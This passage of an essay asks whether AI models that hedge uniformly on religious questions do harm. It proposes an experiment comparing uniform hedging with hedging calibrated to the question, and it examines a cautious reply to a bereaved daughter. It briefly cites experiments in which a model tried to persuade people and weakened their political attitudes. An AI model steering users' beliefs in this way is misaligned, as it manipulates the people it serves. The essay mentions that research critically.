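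How much harm uniform hedging does is an empirical question. There is reason to take the possibility of harm seriously, because in the experiments on political attitudes, conversations with a model weakened those attitudes but didn't strengthen them. However, the model in those experiments was trying to persuade people. Researchers could have people discuss religious questions for several months with either an assistant that hedges everything or one that adjusts its confidence to the question, then ask them whether they think such questions have true answers.

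The cautious reply to the bereaved daughter began, "Nobody can tell you that for certain." A Christian who is certain of the resurrection would say that is false, however humble it sounds, and the daughter may be such a Christian. "I don't know, and people who have thought hard about it disagree" is just as kind, and it leaves her free to think that some of them are right.
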